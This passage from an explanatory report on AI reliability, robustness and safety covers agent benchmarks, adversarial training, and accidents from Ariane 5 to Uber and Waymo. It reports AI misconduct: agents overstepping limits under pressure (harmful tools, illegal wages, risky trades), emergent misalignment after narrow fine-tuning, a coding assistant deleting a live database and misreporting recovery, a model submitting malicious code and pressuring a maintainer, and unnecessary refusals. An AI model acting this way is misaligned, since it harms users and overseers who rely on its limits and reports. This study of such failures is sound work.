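| | Unsafe | No safety failure | All runs | Share unsafe |
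|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,589 | 23,562 | 26,151 | 9.9% |
| Not correct | 5,751 | 21,198 | 26,949 | 21.3% |
| All runs | 8,340 | 44,760 | 53,100 | 15.7% |

If correctness and safety were unrelated, 15.7% of the correct runs would be unsafe:

26,151 × 8,340 / 53,100 ≈ 4,107.

There were 2,589 correct but unsafe runs, or 37% fewer. A correct run was therefore less than half as likely to be unsafe as an incorrect one. Still, about one correct run in ten was unsafe, and someone who checked only for correctness would have approved all of these.

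This doesn't show that getting a task right makes an agent safer at it. Suppose there are two tasks, with 100 runs each, and that correctness and safety are unrelated within each task. On the easy task, 80% of runs are correct and 5% are unsafe. On the hard one, 20% are correct and 25% are unsafe. Of the 100 correct runs, 9% are unsafe (4 on the easy task and 5 on the hard one). Of the 100 incorrect runs, 21% are unsafe (1 on the easy task and 20 on the hard one). These rates are close to ShellBench's, and the gap between them comes entirely from the difference between the tasks.

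Differences between models can have the same effect. The figures for seven of the twelve are as follows.

| Model | Attempts passed | Unsafe, all runs | Unsafe, correct runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
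| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

Models that passed more often were generally safer. Across all twelve, the correlation between the pass rate and the unsafe share is about −0.71. Part of this correlation is built in, because a run passes only if it is correct and also meets the safety criteria. Among correct runs alone, the correlation weakens to about −0.41, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same unsafe share as Claude Fable 5.2, which passes far more often. However, looking only at correct runs favors weaker models, since the tasks they get right are probably the easier ones.

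Gemini 4 Carbon is the clearest exception. It had the fourth-highest pass rate but was unsafe in 20.6% of runs, the same share as GPT-6 Luna, which came last. In two of the harnesses, more than 13% of its runs left no files, and such a run fails every criterion of its task, including any for safety. Excluding these runs lowers its unsafe share to 15.8%, still well above GPT-6 Astra's 9.1%.

The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in the unsafe share, and the choice of harness for 4.7%. Every model faced the same tasks, so the comparison couldn't measure how much the context of use matters, and these figures don't establish that safety is a property of the model.

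### How much of the link comes from the scoring

Some of ShellBench's safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. One task requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered, so an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails the safety criterion, as 79.5% of submissions did. By Koc and colleagues' own reading, six of the ten most-failed safety criteria among the tasks they plan to publish partly measure completeness. Another common failure was to recommend a duplicate or incorrect payment, which most people would call both wrong and unsafe. These overlaps make correctness and safety look more closely linked than they would if the safety criteria covered only harmful actions.

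The correctness criteria are also strict. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right place, but 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files they relied on. A run in the "not correct" row may therefore have given the user a good answer.

The judge that graded 90 of the 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the twelve models in the comparison. It agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of a sample of 278 decisions, but they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it reported in the sample and rejected 3 of its 84 safety passes. The error rate is much lower for passes, but the judge passes 94% of safety criteria, so it could miss about as many failures as it falsely reports. If these small samples are representative, the total number of safety failures may be roughly right while many individual verdicts are wrong. Koc and colleagues add that they record only whether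 a run broke a safety criterion and have no principled way to measure how much harm it would do.

The comparison also depends on whether a benchmark counts an idle agent as safe. An agent that leaves no files fails ShellBench's safety criteria. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on imitation email, calendar and document services, counts idle agents as safe. An agent that does nothing in a safety task scores zero, one that takes a harmful action gets a negative score, and only negative scores count as unsafe. Six models with no instructions for using the services succeeded at 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 0% to 4% of the safety tasks. With full instructions, they succeeded at 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of the safety tasks. The agents without instructions had been safe mainly because they could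 do very little.

With instructions, the most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, was among the most unsafe. It completed 50% of the safety tasks safely, took a harmful action in 23%, and did neither in the remaining 27%. GPT-5.4 completed 41% safely, took a harmful action in 7%, and did neither in 52%. It did less harm partly because it refused to act, sometimes unnecessarily. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a harmful action is than an unfinished task.

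The six models also show how much a single model can change a correlation. Among the five most successful, the correlation between success and unsafe actions is about 0.88, which suggests that capable agents are more dangerous. Adding the least successful model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lowers it to about −0.08. Li and colleagues rightly say only that they found no consistent ordering. The unsafe rates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 8% to 40% for Opus and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4.

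### What a correlation can't show about cause

Even a strong and well-measured correlation between two scores wouldn't show that one property affects the other. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in size, training data and safety training all at once. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained deliberately for calibration and safety, but companies keep the details private, so outsiders can't confirm it. If they are right, safety improved alongside accuracy because developers worked on both, and a developer who worked only on accuracy might not make its models safer.

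A correlation near zero doesn't show that the properties can be engineered separately either. Suppose that greater capability makes agents break more rules, but every developer adds safety training until its agent breaks them in only 10% of test tasks. Weak and strong agents will then break rules equally often, so the scores will show no correlation with capability. The connection would become visible only if someone stopped adding the training.

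The choice of models can also create or hide a link. Developers may withhold a model that scores badly on both capability and safety but release one whose strength in one area makes up for weakness in the other. Capability and safety could then appear to conflict among released models even if they were unrelated across all the models the developers trained. Models from the same developer may also share data and training methods, so they are not fully independent examples. ShellBench's twelve models come from only six developers.

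Comparisons across models are better evidence about measurement than about engineering. Gemini 4 Carbon's results show that a pass rate can't substitute for a safety score, whatever caused those results. Corso and colleagues suggest that developers could also build a reliable model in a more modular way, by combining methods that each improve one score. This is worth trying, but weak correlations don't guarantee that it will work. In their own comparison, training on attacked pictures reduced the wildlife models' accuracy. To find out how a method affects the other properties, a developer has to apply it to a model and measure them all again.

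## Changing one property and watching the others

Several research groups have changed one thing about an AI model, such as its training or the pressure it works under, and then measured its other properties. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether the properties can be engineered separately.

### Robustness against accuracy

Training a classifier on pictures altered to fool it, called adversarial training, makes it more robust to attack but usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is the closest thing to reliability that this research measures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a toy problem in which this loss is unavoidable however the classifier is trained.

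In the toy problem, a classifier must assign each example to class A or class B. One strong clue, with a value of +1 or −1, points to the right class with probability p, say 95%. There are also many weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class A or −η for class B. With 10,000 weak clues and an η of 0.03, each clue is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the right class more than 99% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak clues is therefore more accurate than one that relies on the strong clue.

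An attacker who can shift every clue by up to 2η, or 0.06, hardly changes the strong clue but can move the average of the weak clues for class A from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak clues then point to the wrong class, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time.

A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem. Suppose the strong clue points to A and the weak clues to B. Without an attack, this happens almost only when the strong clue is wrong, in 5% of cases, and the right answer is B. Under attack, it happens whenever the strong clue is right, in 95% of cases, and the right answer is A. The classifier can't tell which situation it is in. To be right 99% of the time without an attack, it can follow the strong clue in at most a fifth of these conflicts (0.01/0.05). Under attack it is then right in at most a fifth of 95% of cases, which is 19%. In general, a classifier with an ordinary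 accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

δp/(1 − p).

A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 96% can be at most 76% accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

The better choice depends on how often attacks happen. Using only the strong clue lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs from 99% to 95% but raises accuracy under attack from 19% to 95%, so it gives more right answers overall if attackers alter more than 5% of inputs. But attackers control that share, and they may attack more often once they know that attacks work.

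Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures differ from the toy problem, where noise can make an example of A look exactly like one of B. In four standard collections of pictures, they measured how far each picture was from the nearest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest pair was 0.21 apart, while attackers in these experiments are usually allowed to change each value by only 0.03. Apart from a few duplicates and noisy pictures, the closest pairs in all four collections were separated by at least about three times the size of the attack.

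If any two classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker can move a picture by less than r, the altered picture is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that always chooses the nearest class would be right on every picture, attacked or not. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on such data.

Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. Finding the nearest class would require every picture that belongs to each class, and developers have only a sample. The collections also contain mostly clear cases, whereas a car's camera also records ambiguous ones, such as pedestrians at the kerb. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, accordingly states the trade-off as a theorem that holds for only some data distributions.

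In practice, the loss of accuracy persists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, across four combinations of images and attacks. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the combination. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Most of the ordinary models came from other projects with their own training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robustness, but the direction of the difference is very consistent.

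Part of the difficulty is that robust classifiers do much better on their training images than on new ones. Yang and colleagues saw this in the three most robust training methods they tested. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the hard part is getting robust classifiers to work on new data, and that the amount of training data matters a lot.

Training a model against stronger attacks can reduce its ordinary accuracy much more than it improves its robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that strengthening the attacks used in one training method raised accuracy under a standard attack from 50.7% to 50.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.1% to 77.6%. The change would produce more right answers overall only if attackers altered more than about 96% of all pictures.

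### Pressure against safety

Other experiments keep the model the same and make its work harder. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 979 imaginary jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and settings where an agent might copy itself. In each job the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one. It was told that either would finish the job and was warned not to use the harmful one. The tools were imitations and could not hurt anyone.

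The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time. After the agent had worked on the job for a while, they sent it up to 12 messages from increasingly senior staff. Each message increased the pressure, for example with a closer deadline or a threat to replace the agent. They repeated every job with six kinds of pressure. A run ended when the agent used the harmful tool or had received all the messages.

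On average, 12 models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of runs before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless name but left its function and the warning unchanged, the average rose to 64.2%. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) gives the example of changing "use_fake_data" to "use_synthetic_data".

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
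|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equally safe without pressure but differed greatly under pressure. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with its operating conditions, just as a failure rate does. If one job in ten came with full pressure and the rest with none, Claude Sonnet 4 would use the harmful tool in about 4.5% of jobs like these and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 11%.

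The new name tests robustness as well as safety, because it changes the input but not the right answer. Asking the models about the rules would not have revealed the problem either. When the researchers asked, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool.

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may overstate the effect of pressure, because the second figure counts a harmful choice at any point in a much longer run. Before the first pressure message, an agent has up to 12 turns. By the end of all 13 stages, it may have had 156. If GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the harmful tool at every stage, it would do so in

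1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 46.5%

of runs, almost exactly the measured 46.1%. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful choices came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered, but every stage after the first also begins with one. Extra time can't explain all the results so easily. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, half of what the researchers measured.

The test is also artificial because the safe tool never works, so an agent can finish the job only by doing harm. In a real office, it could often wait or ask someone to repair the tool. The safe tool fails even before the pressure begins, so the 18.6% does not measure normal work. The scores are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but to predict how often an agent would do harm in use, an operator would also need to know how often its safe tools fail and what else it could do then.

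*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) controls for the effect of extra time. Its agents managed investments or set wages over 30 periods, with a memory of earlier periods. In one version, the target became more demanding every ten periods. In the control, the target stayed the same for all 30.

None of the eight models broke the limit on risky investments in the control. When the target rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, the models broke the limit in an average of 87.5% of their trades over the next ten periods. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages at least some of the time. The three that never did included GPT-5.4, which had broken the investment limit in every trade after the target rose, so even a safety score measured under pressure may not carry over to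 another task.

Resisting a hostile request also did not guarantee that a model would work safely without one. In separate tests with a single decision, all eight models refused when a user explicitly asked them to exceed the investment limit. But two of them exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they were given only a target for returns.

Pressure can even raise an agent's success rate while making it less safe. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) put agents in situations where the obvious way to reach a goal broke a rule, such as a ban on flights when only a flight would arrive in time. GPT-4o satisfied 71% of its safety constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, but its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Jiang and Tang count a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to achieve it, so an operator who watched only the success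 rate would have seen an improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both measures. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plans for violations did not help, as it satisfied 53% of constraints under high pressure.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code may matter.

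At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. One model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so it can't just be a loss of that training.

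Models fine-tuned on one subject can give misaligned answers at high rates to questions outside that subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models on 168 of these questions, with eight answers to each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

A model that gives terrible answers may only have become less capable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked for this by measuring capability and counting only coherent answers. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out items on the subject each model was trained on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. This is good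 evidence that the bad answers in the training data caused the increase in the other models. But each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened. An engineer who knows only the overall rate therefore doesn't know which safeguards the surrounding system needs.

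Wang and colleagues explain the effect through characters that a model learns to imitate from human writing. Some of these characters are malicious and so more likely to give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore strengthen the whole character, including behaviour that never appeared in the examples. They found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that matched such characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the number of such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) were also able to shift behaviour towards or away from misalignment in four other models.

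These interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation between internal activity and bad answers, but the explanation isn't settled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. It reports only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

### What to test again after an update

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code would test whether the new version writes better code. Those tests would not detect emergent misalignment, so the company also needs to repeat its safety tests on subjects other than code.

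A large effect is easy to find with a test that looks in the right place. If 27% of answers are misaligned, a sample of ten independent answers has a 96% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. If the rate is one in 1,000, a similar chance requires about 3,000 answers, by the 3/n rule. The findings of Domingues and colleagues suggest spreading those answers over many kinds of behaviour, since a model may get worse in one and not in another.

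Inspecting the training data is useful but can't replace these tests. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers and researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. Wang and colleagues also sometimes saw mild misalignment after fine-tuning on ordinary human writing, when the resulting models were slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

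Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues found that when only a small share of the training examples was bad, the internal pattern for a malicious character was already more active, though the misalignment score was still 0%. They already knew about this problem, and they don't know how well the method would find an unknown one.

A repair is another update, so it needs testing too. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so testing only general behaviour would have missed some of the original damage. *An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on how long such quick repairs last. Its experiments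 at first showed almost immediate recovery, largely because the training answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Which trade-offs are necessary

A trade-off is necessary if no model could avoid it on the given task. In the toy problem, a classifier that is right 96% of the time ordinarily and 76% under attack is at the limit, and can become more robust only by losing accuracy. A classifier at 96% and 40% could gain up to 36 points of robustness without losing accuracy, so its weakness comes from how it was built. Its developer might still see a trade-off with every training method they tried.

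Showing that a trade-off is necessary therefore requires an argument about the task, not just a series of failed attempts to avoid it. In the wage task, for example, nobody can pay the target wage of 2,200 yuan and also pay at least the legal minimum of 2,320, so the agents had to miss the target or break the law. They could still obey the law, and three models did. Whoever set the target could also have removed the conflict without changing the model.

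Emergent misalignment seems to depend on the training method. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model can learn a narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned, but only if training penalises it for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Otherwise it learns the broad version, which is more stable and efficient. The narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment are separable in principle, but a developer who uses ordinary fine-tuning can't assume that they will stay separate.

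Some interventions have improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Yang and colleagues did this by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to two existing methods for making classifiers robust. The training method proposed in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* beat a leading rival by about 0.5 points on ordinary pictures and 0.3 on attacked ones. Both gains are over other robust classifiers, so the improved classifiers may still be less accurate than ordinary ones.

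Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy depended on the amount of training data. When training pictures were scarce, it could improve ordinary accuracy as well as robustness, most clearly for handwritten digits. With more pictures, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. In the comparison by Corso and colleagues, combining several models raised most of the scores. In a related result from Bunzel, 98 robust classifiers were tested on one version of CIFAR-10, and the one that was most accurate on ordinary pictures combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

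For agents, Jiang and Tang changed the system around the model by separating the part that plans from the part that acts, so that the planner did not see the urgent messages or the failed attempts. Under high pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro then satisfied 56% of its safety constraints instead of 47%, and its success rate rose from 59% to 62%. Qwen3-32B improved slightly on both measures. GPT-4o satisfied slightly more constraints, but its success rate fell from 69% to 63%. The change requires separating planning from action, which may be difficult for a customer who buys a finished agent as an online service.

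## Accidents and incidents in use

An experiment can change one property of a system at a time. Accidents are less controlled, but they involve real systems, and official investigators can often reconstruct them second by second. In several of the best-documented cases, most of the parts worked as specified.

### A rocket with its predecessor's software

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4 rocket, where the software had worked well.

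One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that the launch team could restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

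About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment program had to store a number related to horizontal speed in a space that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number was too big because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit's last output included diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket veered so sharply that it began to break up and self-destructed.

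The inertial reference units were reliable on Ariane 4 but not robust to Ariane 5's flight path. Carrying two gave no protection, because both failed on the same value. The rule that a unit should shut down after any error made sense for random hardware faults, when the spare is probably still working. The inquiry board thought the units could instead have kept supplying their best estimates.

The supplier had tested the unit rigorously on its own, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But nobody tested it against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the units.

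The Ariane 501 failure is strong evidence against adding up separate assessments without checking that they assume the same operating conditions, but weaker evidence against modular assurance in general. The board noted that the unit's specification didn't state the limits on its use, and that stating them would have exposed the mismatch. In response, the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) promised that equipment engineers would tell system engineers how a unit behaves normally and when it fails, and that system engineers would in turn explain how the rocket would use it in flight.

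If safety means freedom from harm to people, the Ariane 5 launch was unreliable but safe. The rocket carried no crew, its self-destruct system worked, and the wreckage fell on an area that was nearly all swamp and savanna. Leveson, who counts a lost mission as an accident, uses the launch as an example of parts that met their requirements but interacted unsafely.

### A wet runway in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in heavy rain at Warsaw and ran off the end of the runway. One pilot and one passenger died. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the aircraft was in working order.

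An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, wing panels called spoilers, and thrust reversers on the engines. Spoilers and reversers can be dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's logic unlocks them only when it detects a landing. The reversers unlocked when the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition, or when wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).

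The pilots had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind. As their manual allowed, they flew in about 20 knots faster than usual, and they banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted, and at touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right wheels touched the ground 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, and the wheel brakes took about four more seconds to start working. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

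Requiring both legs to signal a landing, a two-out-of-two rule, makes a false signal in the air less likely but a missed or late signal on the ground more likely. The crew could not override the rule. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 more metres of runway to stop, less than half the distance it covered while the logic waited for the left wheels. Earlier braking might therefore have prevented the crash, although its effect is uncertain because one side of the aircraft was barely touching the wet runway.

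The braking system was reliable when judged against its specification, but it was not robust to a one-sided landing in a shifting wind, and the aircraft was not safe in those conditions. The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the crew could still have broken off the landing, but added that the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had affected their actions. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the report and concluded that it mentions some fundamental causal factors but leaves them out of its conclusions. For instance, the commission's findings describe the embankment that the aircraft hit, but its statement of causes does not include it.

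### Emergency braking held back in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the car's software had classified the woman. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

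| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
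| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her previous positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

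By the time the software recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It then took no action for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over. If a collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

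A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s², its speed on impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or a little under 30 km/h. Most of this benefit would have disappeared, however, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A correct prediction of her path would have helped more. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away. Even with the gradual build-up, it could have stopped in about 42.

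The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but its classification was not robust. The design reduced false alarms but increased the danger to pedestrians. This trade-off had some justification, since needless hard braking can also injure people, but it made the operator the main protection in an emergency. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

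The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that Uber's poor management of risk contributed. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". If a self-driving system rarely needs help, the person supervising it has less reason to pay attention. Making the software more reliable may therefore make the operator less reliable, so the chance that both fail can't be worked out from tests of each alone.

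After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

### Robotaxis and school buses

In most recent incidents involving school buses and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the cars had no driver on board. US regulators opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus with its red lights flashing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a software problem that could make cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents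 later that month, after the update.

In December, Waymo issued a formal recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, after the recall. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added an incident from 25 March, when children were boarding.

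The case of 12 January involved a person as well as software. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a question about the bus to a remote assistance worker in Michigan, who answered "No", and it drove past. EVMagz, quoting the investigators, adds that six vehicles in all passed the bus while it was stopped. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but a preliminary report describes events and does not settle their probable cause. The wrong answer explains why the car moved off, but not why it needed help with a bus whose lights were flashing, or why one mistaken answer was enough to send it past.

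None of the earlier incidents involved a collision, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, but checking this would require the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered, and the numbers of passings and encounters for human drivers. If the 19 passings came from 1,000 encounters, the failure rate is 1.9%, and if they came from 100,000, it is 0.019%. The incidents show that the cars did not reliably obey the law and that the first repair was incomplete, but not whether children were in more danger than they would have been with human drivers.

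### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping is usually the safe choice for a robotaxi that cannot determine how to proceed. But when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city, a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that a surge of requests had delayed the answers.

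In an invented example, ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. A single car waits half a minute, but if 100 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Each car behaves exactly as it would alone, so tests of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the longer delay.

Whether stopping is safe depends on how many cars stop, where they stop and how soon someone can move them. One stationary car is a nuisance, but dozens can block a fire engine. The power cut was a common cause that affected both the signals and, through the flood of requests, the human back-up. A safety claim for the fleet would need to account for the number of remote workers, which tests of the driving software do not measure.

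### AI agents with access to real systems

In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database from a project of the software investor Jason Lemkin. By Lemkin's account, he had told it not to make any changes without permission. The assistant then incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit apologised and said it would separate development databases from live ones. No official body investigated, so the public account comes mainly from Lemkin and Replit.

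The assistant was neither reliable nor safe, since it broke a clear instruction and misinformed the user. But it also needed access to the live database to do the damage. An instruction in a chat is a weak barrier because the model that has to apply it is the same one that might break it. Pan and colleagues recommend written procedures for agents, and also restricting an agent's access as if it were an untrusted account. A separate program that the agent can't alter would check each action against what people had authorised. This could have made the system safer without making the model more reliable.

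A more capable agent can do harm by carrying out a plan successfully. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access and with the usual cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

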